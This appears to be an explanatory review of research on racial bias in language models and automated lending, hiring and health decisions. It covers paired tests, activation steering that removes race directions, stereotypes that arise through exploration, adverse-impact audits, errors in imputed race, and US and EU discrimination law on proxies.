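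Research on economic decisions makes this explanation more plausible. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that two models copied other people's reported behaviour even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. They warn that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies in language models. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), which covers politics and gender, also reports that giving a model a social identity can worsen or reduce its existing biases.

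Switching Mistral's officer from white to Black moved the short-form gap by 68 basis points, mostly by raising the rates quoted to white applicants. Their average rate rose by 46 basis points, from 4.52% to 4.98%, while Black applicants' average fell by 22 basis points, from 4.83% to 4.61%. This also complicates the idea that the white officer dislikes Black applicants, since most of the change came from how the model treated white applicants.

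Extra financial information also affected the models differently. In Mistral, the difference between the white and Black officers' gaps shrank from 68 points on the short form to 7 on the long one, as statistical discrimination would predict. In Command R+, it grew from 34 to 57. Command R's gap changed direction on both forms when the prompt gave a white or Black officer's race. The new short-form prompt also mentioned a mortgage for the first time, which may have contributed. A labelling error is also possible, because the paper's tables subtract the two groups' rates in different orders.

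The experiment would be more informative if the prompt stated that Black and white borrowers with the same finances repay equally often, which should remove any gap based on inferred risk. The researchers could also ask the model to predict what a white officer would charge each group. If the predicted gap matched the one in the role-play, imitation would be a good explanation.

### The same model before and after alignment training

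Gao and colleagues suspected that alignment training had caused newer hiring models to prefer Black names, but they did not compare a model with its own earlier version. Wang, Shen and Thaler made ten such comparisons in a study of 29 models, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026). Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 US occupations. The candidates differed in qualifications and in stated race, gender and disability, and the researchers used regression to separate the effects.

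Before alignment, the odds of choosing a Black candidate over an otherwise identical White one were about 2% better than even, and after alignment they were about 10% better. The advantage for women rose from under 3% to more than 13%, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to 8%.

These figures make it unlikely that the models' preference for Black candidates simply reproduces prejudice in the original training text. Human employers have tended to discriminate in the opposite direction, and most of the models' preference appeared during alignment.

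The models may still have learned the disability penalty from the original text and shown it only once they could do the task. Before alignment, they also gave almost no weight to qualifications, and a model that chooses nearly at random can't show much preference for anyone. Alignment increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty grew by only 152%, so it became smaller relative to the effect of education or experience.

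Wang, Shen and Thaler also looked for signs of statistical discrimination. When a résumé listed no work experience, which also hid the candidate's skills, aligned models marked down women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than others. This is what one would expect if the models used lower estimates for those groups in place of the missing information. When the skills were visible, the models gave the same groups more credit for them than they gave other candidates. The researchers leave open whether such estimates are accurate.

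One suggested explanation for disabled candidates' worse results is that alignment data covers disability less than gender or race. In the safety examples used to train one model, Olmo-3, conversations advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those advocating gender equality and 40% less common than those advocating racial equality. This is only a correlation. Retraining the model with more examples about disability would test whether the added examples reduce the penalty.

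### Finding a direction for race inside a model

Cook and Kazinnik also looked for race in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. Their method has four steps:

1. Write pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white".
2. Run both sentences through the model and record the activations at every layer.
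3. Subtract one set of activations from the other, so that whatever the sentences have in common largely cancels out.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and find the main pattern in the differences.

If *v*(*x*) stands for all the activations that sentence *x* produces, each pair gives a difference

Δ*v* = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*).

The researchers then use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and they treat it as the model's direction for race.

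A concept intensity score measures how closely a text's activations at a given layer line up with that direction. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, the race direction was (0.6, 0.8) and a word's activations were (3, 1). One common way to score the word is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A word associated with the other group would have a negative score.

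When the prompt named a university instead of stating race, Mistral's scores peaked at the university's name and stayed close to zero elsewhere. The scores for Howard and Brigham Young had opposite signs, and the other four models showed the same contrast. Cook and Kazinnik conclude that the models treat the university attended as an indicator of race.

Two universities are a small sample for that conclusion, and scores for more universities would show whether the direction follows the racial composition of their students. Even a perfect match would establish only proxy capacity, because a model might represent race to help predict text about universities and still set the interest rate from the credit score alone. To show proxy use, a researcher has to change the representation without changing the prompt and check whether the interest rate changes.

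### Adding a control vector

Cook and Kazinnik made such a change with a control vector, which adds a multiple of the race direction to the activations at each layer:

new activations = old activations + *α* × (race direction).

They applied it to only one racial group's applications. They tried values of *α* from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that brought the two groups' quotes closest together.

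Across the 20 combinations of model, form and signal, the average size of the difference between paired quotes fell by about a third. The largest reduction was 72%, for Mistral on the long form with race stated, where the difference fell from 14 basis points to 3.9. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same form, it fell only from 6.5 to 6.1. The reductions averaged about 40% when the form stated race and 28% when it named a university. Some of the university effect could therefore have come from associations other than race, although the method may simply work less well on indirect signals.

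The experiment shows that the race direction can influence the quotes, but not that it caused the original gap. A control vector could offset a gap that had a different cause. The researchers also chose *α* using the same 197 pairs they used to measure the improvement, so the gap would probably shrink less for new applicants. Testing random directions in the same way would show how much of the improvement depends on using the race direction.

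The average difference can also fall while the number of affected applicants rises. On the short form with a university, the control vector cut Mistral's average difference from 29.3 to 16.1 basis points, but the number of applicants who received two different rates rose from 58 to 72. A lender using this method would also need to know or guess which applicants belong to the group whose applications it adjusts.

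### Removing race from a realistic hiring decision

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited the activations for every applicant in the same way. They first showed that instructions against bias worked on simple hiring prompts but failed on more realistic ones. When they added a company's name, location and culture description to the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates.

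One possible cause of the gaps was the diversity language on the company's careers page. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted it, so it was not the cause.

Asking the models for their reasons did not reveal the cause either. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

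To find the race direction, they averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about White people, then took the difference. These prompts came from a separate, artificial set of decisions. They then moved every résumé's activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *u* is the race direction with a length of 1, *v* · *u* is their position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. If the White average is 4 and the Black average is −2, the midpoint is 1, and the edit gives every résumé a position of 1, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell candidates apart. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every token.

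The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points, so the models kept most of their general knowledge.

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés in which only a college suggested race. They added membership of an alumni group to otherwise anonymous résumés, and compared Howard with Georgetown, both in Washington, and Morehouse with Emory, both in Atlanta. The paired colleges share a city and have broadly similar academic standing, which makes this a better comparison than Howard and Brigham Young. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, the historically Black colleges, and the same edit, removing the race direction, eliminated most of that advantage.

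If the models had responded only to a college's reputation or to the rarity of a name, this edit should have left the gap largely intact. The result is therefore good evidence of proxy use, much stronger than a high concept intensity score. It isn't conclusive, because the direction may also encode social class or anything else that differed between the two sets of prompts. A similar edit could show whether OLMo-2's response to dialect involves race, even though the model never identified those users as Black when asked.

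Removing a model's representation of race can't show whether a gap comes from taste-based or statistical discrimination. A model that penalized a group regardless of ability and a model that used race to estimate ability would both need to represent race, so the edit would close the gap in either case.

### Stereotypes about groups that do not exist

These experiments on loans and hiring all use real groups, which appear in the models' training data. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed that source of bias by inventing four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. A model acted as a hiring consultant in a fictional city for 40 rounds. In each round it was given a job and one applicant from each group, chose an applicant, and was told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success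 in every job.

The jobs fell into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured how far a model sorted groups into different classes with a stratification index:

*SI* = 2 − (average uncertainty about a group's job class, in bits).

The index is 0 when every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, which gives each group an uncertainty of 2 bits. The index is 2 when each group works in only one class.

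| Who made the hires | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because 40 hires are too few to spread perfectly evenly. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors, even though they tended to do better on BBQ, the set of stereotype questions.

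The sorting can begin with a single lucky hire. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model tends to choose a Tufa for the next similar job, and that hire has a 90% chance of succeeding too. The model then learns little about how the other groups would have done. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had proposed a similar explanation for false stereotypes in people.

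To check that the models had no earlier associations with the invented names, Wu and colleagues gave each model 400 separate hires with no feedback. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They compare this with the random score of 0.25, but that score comes from runs of 40 hires. With 400, random assignment that hired each group about equally often would score only about 0.02, so some models may have started with weak preferences. Claude Sonnet 4, answering without reasoning, scored highest in this check, and it gave each group fairly similar jobs from one run to the next. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.04 and sorted the groups differently each time, learning from feedback is a much better explanation.

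When the researchers used real groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants) and jobs that match common stereotypes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the applicants about as strongly as before, but in much the same way in every run. This suggests that the models mostly applied associations they already had.

Adding a reward bonus for hiring groups that had rarely worked in a type of job brought most models' index below the random score. Instructing the models to be fair helped less. This supports the idea that the models sorted the groups because they had little reason to try alternatives.

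In another version, the groups did differ, with success rates between 75% and 90% depending on the job. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, but the test was nearly impossible. Even a model that chose every group equally often would have tried each one only two or three times per class of job, far too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from 85%.

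The main experiment shows that a model can treat groups differently without any prejudice against them in its training text. The result doesn't fit taste-based discrimination, because the model has no history with the Tufa that could make it dislike them. It is closer to statistical discrimination based on false beliefs, except that the model's own choices determine which evidence it sees. The model may not need a false belief, either. When all the groups are equally good, hiring from the same one again works as well as switching, so a model can keep doing so without expecting the others to fail.

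Under a mechanism-neutral definition, the model becomes biased once its choice for a job depends on the applicant's group, even if it began with no preference. A paired test at the start could miss this bias. A résumé screener that judges each application separately and gets no feedback on the result can't develop bias this way, but if a system keeps a record of its earlier hires, auditors would need to repeat the test as that record grows.

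## What records of deployed systems show, and how auditors infer race

The records of a system in use show what happened to real applicants, including any disadvantage that a paired test would hold fixed. Experiments show only how a model responds to applications chosen by a researcher. Companies rarely share such records, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, which screened job applicants for employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

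Pymetrics screened applicants by how they played 12 or 16 online games, which were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. The screening did not use names, résumés or language models. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. About 42% of applications were not recommended, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

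### The four-fifths rule

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compares groups by their selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who get through. The impact ratio divides one group's rate by the rate of the most successful group:

*r* = *s*(group) / *s*(most selected group).

If the ratio is below four-fifths and the difference is too large for chance to explain easily, the selection process has an adverse impact on that group. Bommasani and colleagues required a test statistic of at least 1.96, the cutoff for the usual 5% significance level.

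Across all positions together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratios are about 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, so both groups pass. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion from pooled figures. But the US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and pooling can hide a failure, as in this invented example with two positions:

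| Position | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 360 of 400 (90%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Financial analyst | 240 of 600 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.90 |

Both positions fail, and both gaps are statistically significant. The total passes because more of the B applicants chose the warehouse job, for which the model recommended most applicants from both groups. Pooling positions can also combine gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of the study, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

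### Position by position

When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions, which received 14.74% of applications from Asian applicants. Only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants.

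The modest average gap came from large gaps in the minority of positions that failed. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average difference of about 29 percentage points. These extra recommendations would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the actual White rate. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives 29,320 more recommendations and an average difference of about 25 points.

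These counts include a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 136 positions would have failed for Black applicants. The researchers also compared combinations of race and gender, and found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 25.87%, because the best-performing group tends to have a higher rate when the groups are smaller and more numerous.

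In its summary, Stanford HAI says that such tools "increase racial bias", which overstates the findings because the study has no data on whom the same employers would have chosen without the tool. It also describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. The shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position were higher, at 30.7% for Black and 18.5% for Asian applicants.

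Only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people reported it, and they expect the true number of affected applicants to be higher. The percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who disclose their race differ from those who don't. Applicants came from many countries, and the most common city was London, so the researchers were partly using the four-fifths rule as a benchmark for jobs that US law may not cover.

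Some applicants in the records were rejected for every position they applied to. A measure of social bias would miss this harm if it fell equally on every group. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each application had had an independent 42% chance of rejection. The company reused an applicant's gameplay for up to 330 days, so similar models kept rejecting the same people. Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, where the companies' decisions about similar applicants looked independent.

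### What the records leave out

These results do not show whether any group signal reached the models. The models had no race field and no names, so changing an applicant's race while keeping the gameplay the same would make no difference, as with the $75,000 income rule. Some gameplay features may still have had proxy capacity. An auditor could try to predict race from them, then alter the features that best predict it to see whether the recommendation changed, but the study did neither.

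The records also don't show whether the groups differed in ways that mattered for the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, or of how well the scores predicted performance. From the records alone, differences in the game scores could reflect either real differences in suitability or differences in experience with computer games.

Bommasani and colleagues reply that a finding of adverse impact doesn't depend on applicants' quality. Under US employment law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, whatever its cause. It does not necessarily make the employer's conduct illegal, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory method would have served the employers equally well. A person the model screens out without good reason loses the same opportunity whether the cause was prejudice, a proxy or a badly designed game.

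The reply shows that an outcome gap exists and deserves an explanation, but it doesn't establish bias in Cook and Kazinnik's sense, which requires the output to change with a group signal. Whether the models were biased in that sense depends on whether gameplay counts as a hard input or a group signal. Few people would have a firm view on that before knowing what the games measured.

### When the proxy stands in for the outcome

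In a well-known 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software used in US health care to select patients with complex conditions for extra help. The software didn't use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated a high cost as a sign of great need. But Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score.

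Researchers often say that the software used cost as a "proxy" for need, meaning a stand-in for the outcome that the hospital cares about but can't easily measure. Calling a postcode a proxy for race uses the word in a different sense, and cost would be a poor proxy for a patient's race.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. Care for the first will cost $10,000 next year, and care for the second will cost $7,000 because the second patient struggles to get appointments. If the extra help goes to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, only the first patient will get it, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate. Removing surnames and postcodes from the software's inputs would not solve the problem, because the software would still be predicting cost rather than illness.

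Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained a version of the software to predict a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up a larger share of those with the highest scores in this version. A developer has to choose a better target to correct a stand-in for the outcome, whereas correcting a proxy for a group usually requires changing the inputs or how the model uses them.

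A hiring system can have both problems. The models at pymetrics learned to recognise people who played the games like current employees, and this similarity was a stand-in for the ability to do the job. If most of those employees came from one group, and that group played differently for reasons unrelated to the work, the models would have favoured its style of play. This might explain some of the failing positions, especially as employers influenced the models mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples. The company tried to remove such effects before releasing each model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that seven models had this constraint.

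### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bommasani and colleagues used only the race that applicants reported, but many auditors do not have this information. US lenders must record race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for car loans, credit cards or student loans. Health plans lack it for most of their members. Without it, auditors have to infer each person's race, usually from the same kinds of proxy that a biased model might use.

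The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with how often people with a given surname belong to each racial group, according to the census, and adjusts that figure for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write it as

*P*(*r* | *s*, *g*) = *P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *r*) / Σ *P*(*r*′ | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *r*′),

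where *r* is a racial group, *s* is the surname, *g* is the neighbourhood and the sum runs over all groups *r*′.

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, so the odds are 1:1. The person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. The neighbourhood is three times as common among Black people, so the odds become 3:1 and the probability that the person is Black is

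(0.5 × 0.0003) / (0.5 × 0.0003 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.75.

In a country with five White residents for every Black one, the neighbourhood would have three Black residents for every five White ones, even though this person has a 75% probability of being Black. The surname odds already account for the size of each group, and the address adds further evidence, just as Sharma uses a Bayes factor to judge how much a variable reveals. A later version of the method also uses first names. If this person's first name were twice as common among Black people as among White people, the odds would rise to 6:1 and the probability to about 86%.

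The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. Relatives often share a surname and live near each other, which breaks the assumption. If a large White family with this surname lived in the neighbourhood, the method would still give each of them a 75% chance of being Black.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used this method in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which led to a $98 million settlement. Critics objected that such estimates were too unreliable to support a penalty of that size, and later research supported their concern about the size of the measured gap.

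### Why the measured gap can be too large or too small

An auditor can use these probabilities to estimate the gap between groups in two ways. The first is to assign each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and then compare the groups. The second is to split each person between the groups, so that an applicant with a 75% probability of being Black and a 25% probability of being White counts with a weight of 0.75 in the Black group and 0.25 in the White group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method misestimates the gap.

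Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live and, using a 50% threshold, counts everyone in the richer area as A and everyone in the poorer area as B. The first and last rows of the table use their approval rates, and the middle two apply other rates to the same applicants. A positive gap favours group A.

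| Approval rates in the richer area (A, B) | Approval rates in the poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Gap with a threshold | Gap with split weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| 90%, 70% | 40%, 20% | 40 points | 58 | 23 |
| 80%, 60% | 80%, 60% | 20 points | 8 | 3 |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 | 18 |

In the first row, the lender approves everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one. The threshold method puts 30 successful B applicants into group A and 30 unsuccessful A applicants into group B, so a 40-point gap in approval rates appears to be 100 points. Splitting the applicants gives the right answer because approval is unrelated to race within each neighbourhood.

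In the third row, the opposite case, the neighbourhood makes no difference, but the lender approves A applicants 20 points more often than their B neighbours. Both methods mix successful and unsuccessful applicants from the two groups, which shrinks the measured gap from 20 points to 8 with a threshold and 3 with split weights. This row most resembles unequal treatment of similar applicants, which a paired test would detect easily but an auditor relying on imputed race could miss.

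Real lending probably resembles the second row more often, with differences both between and within neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from the census tract alone, because the public data have no surnames. Thresholds overstated the gaps between White and Black or Hispanic applicants, while split weights understated them.

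The size of the overstatement also depended on the threshold. A stricter threshold makes each label more reliable but leaves more people unclassified. The researchers could not classify 6.5% of applicants at a 50% threshold and 63% at 90%. Those still classified at 90% lived in the most segregated areas, and the overstatement was larger. The lower threshold gave smaller errors in these data because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, so lowering the threshold isn't a dependable remedy.

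An auditor of an automated system may have a better option, which is to estimate race from all of the model's inputs together. If the decision depends only on those inputs, people with identical inputs get identical decisions whatever their race, so the split weights give the right gap on average, as in the first row. But the census does not publish racial composition by credit score, savings and loan size, so the auditor would need other data linking those inputs to race.

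### A range instead of a single figure

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that, unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the decision, the data are consistent with many different gaps between racial groups. Neither a better method nor more of the same data can determine which gap is the true one. Without further assumptions, the auditor can only calculate the smallest and largest possible gaps.

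Take the second row of the table. In the richer area, the auditor knows that 70 of the 100 applicants belong to group A and that the lender approved 84, but not which ones. The 16 people the lender turned down might all belong to A or all belong to B. The number of successful A applicants must therefore lie between 54 and 70. In general, for people with the same proxies,

max(0, *P*(group) + *P*(approved) − 1) ≤ *P*(group and approved) ≤ min(*P*(group), *P*(approved)).

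The same rule puts the number of successful A applicants in the poorer area between 0 and 26. At one extreme, the lender could have approved 96% of A applicants and 14% of B applicants. At the other, it could have approved 54% of A and 56% of B. The true gap is 40 points, but the auditor can only place it between −2 and 82, and so can't tell from these records which group the lender favoured.

Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges in real data. They used 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes up to $100,000 and estimated race from county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap, but also zero. Sample size accounted for very little of the uncertainty.

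Better proxies narrow the range. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to give much tighter limits. Surnames combined with small neighbourhoods should also do better than counties, though the mortgage data had no surnames to test this. An auditor can also reduce the range to the single figure that split weights give by assuming that race and approval are unrelated among people with the same proxies. But that assumption rules out racial differences in approval between neighbours, which may be what the auditor wants to find.

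### Imputed race in a regression

Regulators and insurers often use regression to compare prices between groups after allowing for factors such as age. Xin and colleagues studied how the results of such an analysis change when imputed race replaces real race. They matched the records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, with average car insurance premiums for people of the same age, gender and ZIP code.

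The researchers assigned each voter to the most probable racial group. Of the voters they labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. They also mislabelled about 32% of all Black voters as White.

Each label therefore covers a mixture of groups. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were about $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. If mislabelling were the only problem, people under each label would have the average premium of their true group. Those labelled Black would then average only $2.08 above the true White average, because some of them are White. Those labelled White would average $0.37 above the true White average, because some of them are Black, Hispanic or from other groups. The measured gap would be $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap.

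Xin and colleagues prove that errors of this kind always shrink the overall variation between groups if they move as many people from one group to another as they move back. But in their unadjusted comparison of premiums, the gap between people labeled Black and people labeled White was $3.42, larger than the true gap. The gap between people labeled Asian and people labeled White was $1.77, smaller than the true $2.04. After they adjusted for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black-White gap was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74, while the Asian-White gap was almost exactly right.

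The Black gap grew because the labelling errors were related to premiums. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in a mostly Black area, and premiums also vary by area. It may mislabel a White driver in a mostly Black ZIP code with high premiums as Black, and a Black driver in a mostly White ZIP code with low premiums as White. Both errors widen the gap, for the same reason as in the first row of Chen and colleagues' table.

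The design of the data makes this effect especially strong. The premiums are quotes for a standard driver with a clean record and good credit, so they can differ between racial groups only through ZIP code, age and gender. If an insurer charged two neighbours different prices because of their names, these data would not show it, and imputed race would probably understate that kind of gap. The direction of the error in a new audit therefore depends on whether prices differ mainly between areas or between neighbours, and an auditor who lacks racial data may not know which.

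A gap between groups defined by imputed race can still be informative about a system that receives names and addresses. If a model marks down applicants whose details suggest that they are Black, it may do the same to a White applicant with such a name and address. The auditor's label for that applicant would be wrong, but it would match the signal the model received. Under Gawronski and colleagues' definition, this would be bias, as it would be for a White graduate of Howard. The gap would be a poorer guide to how the model treats Black applicants as a whole, because many of them have names and addresses that the method classifies as White.

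To answer that second question, the auditor needs to know some people's actual race. A lender or insurer could ask a sample of customers to state their race voluntarily, then compare their answers with the imputed labels to measure the size and direction of the errors. Xin and colleagues also suggest that a trusted third party could hold the racial data and make the comparison, so that the company never learns any individual's race.

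## How discrimination law treats proxies and causes

United States and European Union law each apply two definitions of discrimination. One depends on why a person was treated a certain way, while the other depends on how a rule affects different groups and whether the organisation using it can justify that effect.

| Legal concept | What a claimant must show | Is intent required? | Can the organisation justify it? |
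|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex | Yes, unless the rule explicitly uses the characteristic | Rarely |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic | No | Rarely |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group | No | Yes, if it meets a legitimate need that a less harmful practice would not meet as well |
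| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | No | Yes, if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim |

The $75,000 income rule falls under the second definition. Until July 2026, the official commentary on US credit rules included a similar example, a minimum income for an overdraft. According to the commentary, such a rule could reject women and minority applicants more often, but was probably lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

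These categories don't match the economists' distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination. A lender that charges one racial group more because its members default more often is engaging in disparate treatment, even without any dislike of the group, because it is using race. In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make female employees pay more into their pension fund, although women live longer on average. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2011 against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps predict claims, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues note in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024).

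US and EU law differ most when a model has no race field but responds to a proxy. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars assume that removing protected characteristics is enough to avoid disparate treatment in the US, unless someone deliberately chose the other variables to disadvantage a group. Without that intent, a claimant would have to rely on disparate impact. Direct discrimination in EU law doesn't require intent, so using a proxy can qualify even if nobody knew about it.

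### When a proxy is "inextricably linked" to a group

Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job at a Dutch youth training centre. The selection committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. In 1990 the CJEU ruled that this was direct sex discrimination. The Court regarded pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time and the employer's concern was money.

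Weerts and colleagues draw two tests from cases like this one, based on Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use. The capacity test is whether the criterion is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. The use test is whether the criterion led to less favourable treatment of the claimant.

Courts have not drawn a clear boundary for the first test. UK judges require an exact correspondence, meaning everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group. Their standard example is a swimming pool that gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay while women of the same age did not. Men of other ages lost nothing by the policy, but this did not defeat the claim.

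The CJEU has been less strict about requiring an exact correspondence between a proxy and a protected group. In a 2021 case, it found that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. It found this even though the ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

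Weerts and colleagues infer that courts look for a deterministic rather than statistical link between a criterion and a protected characteristic. A judge can ask whether the criterion would have applied to the claimant "but for" the protected characteristic. For example, an employee who covers her hair only because she is Muslim would be unaffected by a headscarf ban if she were not Muslim. The researchers acknowledge that no court has expressly stated this requirement.

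A statistical measure can miss a close link between a proxy and a protected characteristic. In US census data from 1994, 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were male, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as wives were female. But the household relationship variable scored only 0.271 for its overall association with sex, on a scale from 0 to 1, because other categories, such as "own child", contained many people of both sexes. Statistics can also suggest a link that a court might not accept. All 23 people in the data whose native country was Laos were classed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the CJEU has ruled that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

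An auditor can apply the use test to a single variable by changing it and rerunning the model, as in a paired test. The proxy doesn't have to be the main cause of the result, but it must have a significant influence, not just be a background fact. In one UK case, a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship ended, and she argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim of direct sex discrimination because it attributed the dismissal to the breakdown of the relationship.

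If a claimant meets both tests, the organisation generally cannot defend the treatment as justified. A ride-hailing company accused of indirect discrimination might argue that a facial recognition system with unequal error rates is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. It could not normally use that defence against a claim of direct discrimination, though EU law makes an exception for some age rules. The lack of a defence is a good reason to keep the capacity test narrow. If any correlation with race counted as an inextricable link, a lender could not defend its use of credit scores by showing that they predict repayment.

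### A postcode and a first name

In the imaginary city with two postcodes, the credit-scoring model deducts 20 points from everyone who lives in South, where 90% of residents are Black. The deduction easily meets the use test. It probably fails the capacity test, because White residents of South lose 20 points too. A Black resident would also struggle to show that they would live in North but for their race, since some Black people live there. The claim would therefore probably be for indirect discrimination, and the lender could try to justify the deduction, for example by showing that homes in South often flood.

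The legal position changes if the lender chose South because of who lives there. In the US, this would be redlining, a form of disparate treatment. In *CHEZ* (2015), a similar case before the CJEU, a shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read easily. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents.

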